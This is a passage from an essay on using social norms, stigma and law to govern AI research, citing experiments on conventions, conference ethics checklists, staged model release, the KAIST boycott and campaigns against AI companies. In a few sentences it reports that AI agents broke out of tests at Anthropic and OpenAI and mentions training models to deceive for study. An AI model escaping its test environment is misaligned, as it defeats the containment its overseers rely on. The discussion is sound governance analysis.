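If hardly anyone tests properly, publishing the average level of testing could make things worse. Schultz and colleagues point to some early evidence that people respond to hearing that a small but fast-growing share of others do something. A true statement that "a third of teams now publish their safety tests, up from a tenth last year" might therefore work where "a third of teams publish their safety tests" would not.

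### How many people it takes

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members saw a photograph of a face and each typed a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name.

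The experimenters then added confederates who kept typing a different name. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other members adopted the new name. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between the new name failing and succeeding.

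A quarter can defeat three quarters because the confederates never change their minds, while everyone else goes by recent experience. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, an ordinary member remembers her last 12 partners and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. If each partner is a confederate with probability *p*, her chance of switching is:

P = Σ (from *k* = 7 to 12) of C(12, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>12−*k*</sup>

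C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* partners out of 12. In a group of 24 with four confederates, *p* is 4/23 and the chance is about 0.2%. With six confederates, *p* is 6/23 and the chance is about 1.8%, roughly ten times as high. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so a few unusual runs of partners can start a cascade.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. Earlier simulations had suggested 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested 30% to 40%.

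For AI, how the participants were paid matters more than the percentage. They earned money by agreeing and had no stake in which name won. Some research conventions have similar incentives. If a quarter of laboratories adopted one format for reporting safety tests, the rest might follow because shared formats are convenient. But a company can gain by not delaying a release even when all its rivals delay theirs, so a committed quarter might never persuade the rest to delay by example alone.

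### Messengers, and Russell's bridge builders

A norm can also repel people who dislike the group it seems to come from. Schultz and colleagues describe a reanalysis of Opower's data by Costa and Kahn, who found that some politically conservative households used more electricity after receiving the reports. These households already used more electricity than average, gave nothing to environmental organisations and did not pay for renewable energy. Schultz and colleagues suspect these households saw saving energy as the habit of people they wanted to distance themselves from.

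This evidence about messengers is indirect because nobody varied who sent the reports, but it suggests that an engineer who sees safety campaigners as enemies of AI may not care how many of them test their models. She is more likely to care about the practices of engineers she would like to work with.

In a 2015 interview with *Science*, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, argued that researchers should make safety part of how they define their work. Civil engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of designing it, not as a separate specialism. On this view, an AI system that its owners cannot control is a bad system, however capable it is.

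Russell later made the proposal technical. Researchers had usually defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions achieve its objectives. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he proposed building machines whose actions achieve *our* objectives but that are uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off, since a person trying to do so probably has information it lacks.

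The comparison with bridges is somewhat too generous to AI. Engineers know a great deal about why bridges fall, and a collapse is hard to hide or to blame on the user. AI researchers often disagree about what a safe system would be, so they could accept Russell's definition and carry on as before. In the survey of conference authors, a strong majority said they wanted safety research to have more priority, which is close to his view, but the survey did not measure whether they designed anything differently.

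### Getting people to practise what they preach

People can say they support a practice without following it. In a 1972 study of litter, 94% of the people interviewed favoured picking it up, but only 2% picked up a piece the experimenter had left for them to find. Dickerson, Thibodeau and colleagues tried to close this kind of gap during a drought in California, as described in *Using Cognitive Dissonance to Encourage Water Conservation* (1992).

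The researchers approached 80 women on their way from a university swimming pool to the showers, all of whom said they favoured saving water. Some signed a flyer that urged others to take shorter showers and ended "If I can do it, so can you!" Some answered questions that reminded them how often they wasted water. Others did both, and a control group did neither. A second experimenter, who didn't know what each woman had done, pretended to shower nearby and timed her with a waterproof watch.

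The control group showered for an average of 302 seconds, compared with 220 seconds for the women who both signed and answered the questions. Women who did only one averaged 240 to 250 seconds, a difference from the control group that could have been due to chance. Dickerson and colleagues attribute the shorter showers to cognitive dissonance, because only the women who did both had urged others to save water and recalled wasting it themselves.

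With 20 women in each group, the experiment was too small to show that doing both worked better than doing one. In each of the three treated groups, 14 women turned the water off while soaping, compared with seven in the control group. A public commitment may therefore have some effect without the reminder. In other studies that Dickerson and colleagues cite, public commitments reduced households' energy use for six months or more.

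AI researchers who sign open letters have made a commitment, but usually no one reminds them of times they fell short of it. An organiser could ask each signatory to describe a project that she released with less testing than she would now recommend. The questions at the pool were friendly and private, which fits Baum's advice on how to approach researchers. A commitment has to be public to work this way, which rules out the anonymous signatures on "Pacing the Frontier". Even a researcher who regrets cutting her tests short may not control the release date.

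### NeurIPS asks authors about society

The longest-running attempt to build such a norm within AI began in 2020, when the organisers of the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a broader impact statement covering the work's good and bad consequences for society. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that this did not apply to them.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that about 10% had opted out of writing an ethics statement. Even among theory papers, three quarters attempted one. The statements averaged 169 words and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. The GPT-3 team included people who mainly analysed risks such as misuse and unfairness.

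Quality was harder to measure. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively, which they call a crude proxy. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) and found that some researchers left out negative effects. In a separate survey, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% of respondents had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said the thinking was the most valuable part.

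Ashurst and colleagues largely blame the incentives. Authors had to write something, but nobody required it to be good, and there was little official guidance. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) also observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that conferences assess impact near the end of a project, while a funder can ask about it at the beginning. An author who discovers a serious risk just before the deadline can describe it but has little time to redesign the system.

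### The statement becomes a checklist

In 2021, the NeurIPS organisers dropped the compulsory statement and added a question about negative impacts to a longer checklist. They said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The idea also spread. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) lists similar requirements at other major conferences on machine learning, computer vision and language technology.

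The checklist is still compulsory, and the conference will reject any paper without one, according to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Reviewers can see the answers and use them as one factor in their evaluation. But authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why in a sentence or two, so they can comply fully without discussing society.

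Some papers answer "no" on broader impacts. *COMPASS* (2026), a paper on using language models to set up optimisation problems, does so and explains that it focuses on technical matters. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, also answers "no", because it briefly covers benefits but no harms. Two papers can't show how common this is, and neither omission looks dangerous, but they do show how little the rule demands.

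EMNLP, a language technology conference, published the checklists of its accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 3,214 of them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They report that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. In the main part of the conference, about 45% of the explanations for a "no" were missing or had ten words or fewer. A short explanation can be adequate, so word counts are only a rough guide to quality. But 281 checklists in the main part (15.5%) contained contradictions, which are harder to excuse.

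Authors were much better at answering questions about their experiments than questions about risks. This is what we would expect if Russell's argument is right, because researchers already see fully describing an experiment as part of good work. Another possible explanation is that experimental settings are easier to report, because authors have them on file but have to imagine the risks.

A "yes" is weak evidence too. Jinnath and Zhao found that authors who claimed to discuss risks sometimes pointed to a section that covered only technical shortcomings. They also cite an earlier study in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, which gives authors a reason to answer "yes". Publicising the 53% could also have the same effect as in San Marcos, where the light users learned that most others used more, because the conscientious minority would learn that most of their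 colleagues don't bother.

### Whether ethics reviews change the research

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the research itself. They used ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes its reviews and rejected papers. Reviewers there can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The team found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

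| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

In some of those 76 papers, authors made substantial changes, such as adding safety evaluations, removing information that identified people, obtaining consent or restricting access to their data. More often, they made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. One author described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

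The 17% figure shows that most authors who took a flagged project elsewhere did not change the disputed methods. It may overstate the flags' effect, because some authors who made changes might have made them anyway, and there was no comparison with similar papers that nobody had flagged. It may also understate the effect, because Nishi and colleagues could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and they left out papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may also have made changes.

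The interviews support the advice about respected messengers, although only three of the 25 authors invited agreed to be interviewed. One complained that reviewers had focused on a single aspect "instead of seeing a larger picture". Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to each paper's subject, so that authors can less easily dismiss criticism as a misunderstanding.

### Staged release since GPT-2

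Researchers can also change how they release a system. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. The delay was meant to give others time to study the risks. Before OpenAI released the full model, two researchers from Brown University built and published one of similar size.

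No rule required this, so there was no formal compliance to measure. OpenAI visibly changed its decision about release but not the model's design. In 2020 the company went further with GPT-3, letting people use the model only through OpenAI's servers. This allowed OpenAI to cut off abusers, but also to charge customers and keep the model from competitors, so the decision is weak evidence of how strong the safety norm was.

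Restricted release has since gained some official approval. By 2024, the NeurIPS guidelines listed "gated release of models" among the ways to reduce harm, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024). But developers are far from unanimous about restricting release. *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts* (Jackson and Scott, 2026) points out that anyone can easily download image generators and use them to make pornographic fakes of real people. Holding back one model does not protect people from an equally capable model that another developer has published.

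Another limit of staged release is that restrictions on users cannot stop a model that its developer has not yet released, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Staged release is based on the assumption that the danger begins when outsiders get access to a model. For agents that can break out of a test, restrictions need to start earlier, with limits on what the agents can reach inside the company.

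Developers have also begun to release knowledge in stages, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their findings on encryption. As with GPT-2, outsiders can see that the companies changed what they published, but not whether they changed what they were willing to investigate.

### Paperwork, and what it can become

Critics can reasonably reply that norms like these turn into paperwork or public relations as soon as following them becomes a disadvantage. A company losing customers to a faster rival can shorten its safety tests while keeping its safety web page, and some companies have withdrawn their pledges altogether. Academics compete too, for grants and places at conferences.

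Jackson and Scott use the term "sidepromising" for justifying potentially harmful research by its hypothetical benefits. The phrase "search and rescue" appeared in 155 papers at one major robotics conference over 20 years. Much of the research that claims this purpose deals only with the search, which is equally useful for surveillance or for finding someone to kill. Jackson and Scott blame a system in which scientists need both moral approval from their colleagues and money from funders such as the military. They did not count how many of the 155 papers had a plausible use in rescue, so the size of the problem is unknown. But if they are right, a stronger norm that research should benefit society could lead scientists to write more convincing justifications without changing their research.

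Required ethics statements can have a similar effect. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that researchers often wrote them without engaging with the ethics of their work, and warned that some checklists make ethics look like bureaucracy. Computer security researchers interviewed for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) worried about boilerplate. One doubted that reviewers could judge anything beyond the write-up: "I don't think you can determine if the research was done ethically".

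Routine reporting can create expectations that conferences later enforce. NeurIPS began by asking for a paragraph. A year later, according to Nishi and colleagues, it accepted several papers only on condition that their authors addressed ethical concerns, and rejected one outright. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) records similar changes at security and privacy conferences, including compulsory ethics sections, research ethics committees and an explicit right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

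So far, conferences have found it easiest to enforce that authors submit a form. How useful the form is depends on what it asks. If it asks "Did you discuss potential risks?", authors can answer "yes" and a busy reviewer won't check. Another team could try to reproduce the answer to "Which dangerous abilities did you test for, and what did you find?", and leaving it blank would be embarrassing.

Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially, so that they can't escape a concern by changing conferences. They also propose an ethics review before the full paper is submitted, while authors can still change their data and experiments. Stanford researchers went further in 2020 with a process that makes ethical reflection a condition of receiving a grant, so that scientists have to think about harm before they build anything.

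All of this affects only people who want something from a conference or a funder. A company that keeps its research secret and pays for it from its own revenue doesn't submit a checklist. Its engineers may still hold one another to a high standard, but outsiders can't verify this unless the company gives them access or a law requires it to.

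## Stigmatising a line of research

Colleagues can enforce a norm by thinking less of anyone who breaks it. They need no inspectors or legal powers. Their disapproval can also influence people whom a conference checklist can't, such as scientists in secretive companies, who still have friends and former classmates outside. But it can lead those scientists to hide more of their work.

### How disapproval reaches a researcher

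A stigmatised scientist can lose a job, a grant, a publication or a collaborator. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005), in *Science*, reported on interviews with 41 researchers at leading American university departments. One interviewee described a graduate student who lost a job offer after the employer learned that the student had worked on a study of race and intelligence.

*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) gives more examples from the same interviews. A state agency stopped funding a study of whether alcoholics could learn to drink moderately, and the scientist in charge left the field. A psychologist said that anyone who studied extrasensory perception would "hear whispers in the hall". Another psychologist's student wanted to study sexual harassment but had to change her subject because she could not find companies willing to let her ask their employees about it.

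Most researchers avoid work that might get them into trouble. The interviewees mentioned the fear of punishment more often than any other constraint, and they had learned what to fear from stories about colleagues. One addiction researcher avoided studying a treatment that paid cocaine users for clean urine tests, although he believed it worked very well. He had no particular incident in mind, but he could imagine a hostile headline in the local paper.

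Even one determined critic can influence what a researcher chooses to ask. An activist accused a psychologist of "murderous behavior" because his anonymous survey could not identify people with HIV who were having unsafe sex. The university and the police supported the psychologist, but he still became more inclined to ask about incidents from years ago than about recent ones.

Disapproval can also change how scientists see themselves. A neuroscientist credited animal rights activists with making researchers everywhere more careful about how they treated animals. A microbiologist who avoided work on primates explained, "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible." The activists had persuaded the neuroscientist but only deterred the microbiologist, who might well start using primates if the threats stopped.

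Nearly half of the 41 scientists felt constrained by formal rules, but as a group they felt more affected by informal ones. About 42% said critics had targeted their own work. These figures don't describe science as a whole, because Kempner, Perlis and Merz deliberately chose controversial fields, and only one interviewee was a computer scientist. The interviews may also have missed many projects that scientists had decided against, since few researchers in a pilot study could easily recall one.

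Tenure seems to offer little protection from informal pressure. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, asked 470 professors what they would risk by speaking openly about ten taboo subjects. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating was 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by some colleagues and only 18 for losing their jobs. Tenured and untenured professors censored themselves almost equally.

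Most of these professors opposed punishing colleagues for unwelcome conclusions, so a researcher may fear hostility that most of the department doesn't feel. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Still, the results suggest that a vocal minority can create a stigma. A campaign against a line of AI research could do the same, and everyone involved might then mistake silence for agreement.

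### What scientists did when Congress attacked their grants

The best evidence of how researchers respond to stigma comes from politicians' attack on research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In July 2003, Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to withdraw five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected his proposal by two votes. That October, a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, mostly for research on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The NIH reviewed and defended the grants, and none of the scientists lost their funding.

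Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists about three years later. Of the 162 involved, 82 replied.

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 scientists |
|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from later NIH applications | 51% |
| Reframed studies to make them less controversial | 7% |
| Dropped studies or chose not to renew them | 17% |
| Changed careers | 5% (four people) |
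| Felt pride at being on the list, without anxiety or anger | 10% |

About a quarter of the researchers changed the research itself, a large effect given that nobody lost a grant because of the attack. Of the four who changed careers, two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one left academic research.

But scientists much more often disguised their research. They deleted words such as "gay", "needle-exchange" and "AIDS" from titles and summaries, sometimes on the advice of NIH staff. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one explained. Most thought these changes were cosmetic. Some scientists who took pride in being attacked said it made them more determined to finish their research, but they censored their applications too.

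The disguise also made the effects of the attack harder to measure. Kempner could not search the NIH database to find out whether funding for research on sexuality had fallen, because the scientists had removed the words she would have searched for. A campaign against a line of AI research could run into the same problem. If activists made "self-improving AI" a shameful phrase and then found fewer papers that used it, they could not tell from this alone whether laboratories had stopped the work or started calling it "automated engineering". They would learn more from what the laboratories build and whom they hire.

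Kempner cautions that the survey can't prove that the controversy caused the changes. It had no comparison group and relied on scientists' memories. The attack also came from politicians whom many of the scientists considered prejudiced. Criticism from respected colleagues would be harder to dismiss, so it might change more scientists' minds and lead fewer to disguise their work, but the survey didn't test this.

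### The taboo on cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. A common objection is that the prospect of a cheap remedy could weaken efforts to cut greenhouse gas emissions. For years, most climate scientists left the subject alone, although no law stopped them from modelling it on a computer. *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering* (Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues, 2014) found only 16 publications on solar geoengineering between 1990 and 2007.

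The taboo was never complete. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 essay collection, the political scientist Ina Möller writes that in 1965 American presidential advisers suggested scattering reflective particles over the oceans. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, later promoted a plan for the upper atmosphere. By then he was estranged from much of the scientific community, and few climate scientists took the plan seriously.

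In 2006, Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that research on solar geoengineering "should not be tabooed". According to RIFS (2021), a research institute in Potsdam, he revised the essay many times with colleagues and chose to publish it despite the controversy. The journal printed it alongside six critical commentaries. RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, had predicted before the essay appeared that people would take Crutzen more seriously than the physicist Edward Teller because Crutzen had a stronger reputation in the field.

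Research then grew quickly. Oldham and colleagues counted 15 publications on solar geoengineering in 2008, nearly as many as in the previous 18 years combined, and 49 in 2013. Publications on all kinds of climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008. Most of that increase was in research on removing carbon dioxide from the air, which was not the subject of Crutzen's essay.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes a steeper rise, from one or two papers a year before 2006 to more than 50 in 2009. That is hard to reconcile with Oldham and colleagues' count, which works out to an average of about 28 solar geoengineering papers a year from 2009 to 2012. The higher figure may include other kinds of geoengineering.

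It is also unclear how much of the growth Crutzen caused. Möller notes that American and British research bodies and the US Defense Department were already organising workshops and reports on geoengineering in 2003 and 2004. She thinks these probably mattered at least as much as the essay. Crutzen and his colleague Mark Lawrence later made the fairly modest claim, in a paper summarised by RIFS, that the essay and its commentaries "contributed to breaking the 'taboo'". The subject was probably already becoming respectable, and a Nobel laureate's essay made it safer for others to join in.

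Disapproval has had more lasting success against outdoor experiments. According to AI Impacts, scientists tried to carry out two experiments with particles in the upper atmosphere between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead. Environmental groups campaigned against them, and government funders were reluctant to pay for such work. *Solar Radiation Modification*, a 2025 paper from the United Nations Environment Programme, reports that funding for the field rose from about $35 million in 2010–2014 to over $110 million in 2020–2024. Even so, most of the research was modelling and theory.

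One likely reason is that opponents have more chances to stop an outdoor experiment than a paper. An experiment needs equipment, a site and usually somebody's permission, while a scientist needs only a computer and a willing journal to publish a paper. Publishing an AI algorithm is more like publishing a paper, and building a huge data centre is more like running an outdoor experiment.

The number of people to persuade also matters, and AI has many thousands, far more than a field that produces one paper a year. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo that worked on an obscure subject would work on AI, because so many people have already built careers in it.

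### The boycott of KAIST

The clearest success for stigma in AI came in April 2018, after KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a research centre for AI and defence with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. More than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of the whole university in an open letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

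The president, Sung-Chul Shin, quickly gave that assurance, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. The centre stayed open.

The signatories had leverage because a university that wants to be among the world's best needs foreign colleagues, and KAIST gave up little by making the promise. But Shin said that KAIST had never intended to build such weapons. If so, the boycott may have changed only what the university said in public. A public promise still has some value, since breaking it would embarrass the university and give its staff grounds to object. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a defence centre has kept its promise.

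### Condemning GPT-4chan

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes popular videos about machine learning, released GPT-4chan, a language model he had trained on posts from a section of the message board 4chan notorious for racism. He had also let it post thousands of messages there without telling users that a machine was writing them.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a public condemnation, which several hundred people signed. They objected to the deployment but accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as detecting it. They also complained that AI researchers lacked shared norms for releasing models responsibly. They wanted to establish such norms more than they wanted a concession from Kilcher.

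Hugging Face, which hosted the model, had already blocked downloads when the signatories published their condemnation, so the condemnation did not cause the block. Copies remained available elsewhere. Kilcher called the project a prank and disputed that it had done any harm.

Kilcher was also much less vulnerable to the signatories' disapproval than KAIST had been. He had his own audience, and controversy can attract more viewers. The condemnation may have influenced students and researchers who cared more about Stanford's opinion, but nobody can count any models they chose not to release because of it.

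### The statement on Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

According to The Next Web, the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The statement came shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, when a company has particular reason to care about its reputation. By early December, it was too soon to know whether the statement had affected investors, recruitment or Anthropic's plans.

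A company that presents itself as careful has more to lose from such a charge than one that never has. This gives critics leverage, and it is fair to test a company's claims about itself. But if engineers and customers leave for a rival that is no more careful, the world is no safer, and other companies may decide to promise less.

It is also harder to say what would satisfy the signatories than it was with KAIST. Anthropic could answer one complaint by restoring its commitments to pause. But people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to stop are unlikely to agree on what would make a company safe.

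### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, would go much further. In his essay, he predicts that a moral backlash could delay advanced AI more than regulation would. He argues that legislators are slow, but people can quickly come to see an activity as evil and act on that feeling in several countries at once without a treaty. Investors could withdraw their money, suppliers could refuse to sell, and AI researchers' friends and families might become ashamed of them.

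The history of geoengineering supports part of this argument, because informal disapproval discouraged research in many countries for years without an international ban. Kempner's survey also shows that a threat can change what scientists do even if nobody carries it out.

The weakest part of Miller's proposal is its target, which is everyone who works on AI. "AI" covers spam filters, medical scanners and translation tools as well as attempts to build superintelligence. People who use some of these every day may find it hard to believe that everyone who works on them is wicked. Most AI researchers would not believe it either, judging by how few in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Many would probably dismiss a general condemnation as ignorant, and some might resist the pressure, as people do in experiments on reactance.

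Miller could reply that a crude measure is better than none if the alternative is extinction. This would be a strong argument if the stigma worked, but a weak or partial stigma could make AI more dangerous, because it would affect some people more than others.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 30 of them unusually cautious. Stigma drives out half of the cautious ones and a tenth of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

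| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious researchers | 30 | 15 |
| Other researchers | 70 | 63 |
| Cautious share of the staff | 30% | 19% |

The laboratory has lost more than a fifth of its staff, which should slow it down for a while. It has also lost half of the people most likely to object to a dangerous release. Whether this is a good trade depends on how easily the laboratory can replace the staff it lost and how much the cautious staff could influence decisions.

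No one seems to have measured whether cautious AI researchers would leave first. Kempner looked for characteristics that distinguished the scientists who censored themselves from those the attack emboldened, and found none, although the sample was small. The assumption that cautious researchers would leave first is plausible because people who already worry about AI are closer to agreeing with its critics.

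Hostility can also make researchers withhold information that critics and regulators need. One scientist who worked with animals refused to speak to Kempner until she proved she came from a university. According to CBS News' *Scientific Method*, he feared she was gathering information for activists who planned to storm the building. An AI engineer who expects outsiders to call her a villain may be just as reluctant to tell them about a failed safety test. Laboratories already control much of what regulators can see, so a campaign that makes them more defensive could be seriously harmful.

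Miller is also one of the many co-authors of *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023), which warns that ostracism in science can create a false consensus, reduce public trust and leave sensitive subjects to extremists. The two positions are compatible, because Clark, Jussim and colleagues accept that limits may be reasonable when research increases the risk of nuclear war, pandemics or other existential catastrophes. But they want people to measure such harms openly instead of trusting their intuitions, and moral disgust spreads quickly partly because people don't wait for measurements before they feel it.

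### When safety research becomes disreputable

Stigma can also fall on the people trying to make a technology safer. The philosopher Huw Price argues that a subject can get stuck in a "reputation trap", and gives cold fusion as an example. In 1989, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce their results, and the subject became a joke. Any scientist who took new claims seriously then risked ridicule, so good scientists stayed away, which made the subject look even less respectable.

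Price argues that reputation can stop people from checking an idea like cold fusion, which is a serious mistake if the possible benefit or danger is very large. He does not claim that cold fusion works. Google later paid about 30 scientists to look again, and in 2019 they reported finding no evidence of it. The sceptics seem to have been right in this case, but checking required a wealthy sponsor.

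Price has applied the same reasoning to scientists who warn about catastrophic technology, because their colleagues may dismiss them as doomsayers. This has happened in research on AI risk, where some academics regarded colleagues who discussed runaway AI as crackpots.

A stigma against dangerous AI could also discourage some safety research, because that research can look much like the work the stigma was supposed to stop. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a safety researcher has to ask it to try. She may also have to train an AI system to deceive people to study how one might do so.

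Similarly, AI Impacts observes that opponents of geoengineering object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, but that this evidence is missing partly because opponents have prevented the experiments. There may be good reasons to oppose a particular test, but a lack of evidence is a poor one if the same people are preventing anyone from gathering it.

### When to use stigma

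Stigma is most likely to do more good than harm when it has a narrow target. One scientist told Kempner, Perlis and Merz that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen". That rule doesn't affect nearly all of the other work in microbiology. It can be broken, and in 2011 two laboratories caused an outcry by revealing that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. But scientists could still argue about whether a particular experiment was acceptable without condemning the whole field.

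An AI campaign could similarly object to releasing a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons, or to letting an untested agent use the open internet. It should say plainly that defensive research is acceptable, as the critics of GPT-4chan did about training on toxic text. It is also more likely to succeed if many researchers already find the conduct repugnant. The KAIST boycott had this advantage because conference authors strongly opposed autonomous weapons.

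Outsiders also need to see the conduct. They can see a product launch, a published model or a partnership with an arms manufacturer, but usually not a training run inside a company. A stigma against hidden conduct falls mainly on people who admit to it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. If critics had treated the disclosure as the offence, the next company would have had a reason to keep quiet. Campaigners can avoid this by reserving their harshest criticism for concealment and failure to fix the problem.

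The people a campaign criticises also need a way to end the stigma. KAIST's critics privately asked the university for an assurance before they went public, and then said publicly exactly what would end the boycott. The taboo on geoengineering had no such condition, so the subject stayed off limits until scientists with enough standing ignored the taboo. A laboratory that will be shunned whatever it does has no reason to change, and its staff have no argument to take to their managers. A campaign against a laboratory that skips safety tests could end when independent evaluators confirm that the laboratory has run them, and the organisers should name those evaluators before the campaign begins.

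## Combining law and norms, and choosing the order

Law and norms can make up for each other's weaknesses. A boycott ends when people stop taking part, while a law can stay in force after they lose interest. But inspectors see little of what happens inside a laboratory unless someone there tells them. Norms can make a law nearly self-enforcing if researchers already accept the rule and report colleagues who break it, much as neighbours help enforce dog-waste laws. A law can also change what researchers think is right. The order matters because a government that legislates before researchers agree with it may find nobody willing to help enforce the law.

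### How a law changes opinions

The expressive effect of a law is the influence it has by signalling what society approves of, apart from its penalties. In *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that legislators can use this effect to shift a norm, even if the police rarely enforce the law.

The law and economics scholar Robert Cooter explained how this can happen without anyone changing their values. Suppose a woman dislikes smoke in restaurants but suspects nobody would support her if she complained. A smoking ban gives her reason to think others would. Once people like her start complaining, smokers expect complaints and put their cigarettes out, so the ban needs hardly any fines. In *Three Effects of Social Norms on Law* (2000), Cooter distinguishes this effect from deterrence and internalisation, in which people come to want what the law requires.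 Only internalisation changes people's motives in the way Baum's intrinsic measures are meant to.

The expressive effect is hard to measure because governments tend to ban things that people already dislike. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoided this problem by studying actions that become illegal at a precise threshold, such as a speed limit. Driving just above a limit is hardly more dangerous than driving just below it, so if people disapprove much more strongly of the faster driver, the law is probably the reason. In the experiments, 7,000 participants in Britain, the United States and China read short descriptions of someone's behaviour and rated how socially appropriate it was. They were paid for matching the ratings that others gave, which rewarded them for reporting the norm rather than their private opinion.

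Lane and colleagues found that laws can change norms, and this held across different samples and measures. An earlier version by Lane and Nosenzo, with about 800 participants, found that laws did so "often, but not always", and more strongly in some situations than in others. Both versions measured what people thought others would approve of rather than how people behaved, and neither focused on scientists.

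A legal limit on the computing used to train an AI model could have a similar effect. Researchers might become more suspicious of training runs just above the limit, but more relaxed about runs just below it. Being more relaxed about the smaller runs would be a mistake if better algorithms had made them equally dangerous.

### A ban that people could evade

Some supporters of banning research into AI that surpasses people argue that a ban would slow the work even if determined researchers could evade it. Researchers generally want to publish their ideas and to do work that their society considers good or at least harmless. A scientist could still work on the forbidden problem in secret, but she could not present her results at a conference or easily defend the work to her friends.

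Such a law might target aims instead of defining a dangerous program. It could forbid anyone to conspire to build AI that surpasses people, or to pay for work with that stated purpose. Courts already judge intentions when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. But intentions are hard to prove, and a company could rename its project "a scientific assistant", much as scientists removed sensitive words from their NIH applications.

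The argument is most convincing for academics, who need publications. Stern's study found that biologists accepted lower pay from firms that let them publish, which suggests that the desire to publish can be strong. Company researchers who already work in secret would lose less. But a company could no longer openly advertise these jobs, and anyone who joined would know that a colleague might report them.

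### Why a sudden law can lose its informers

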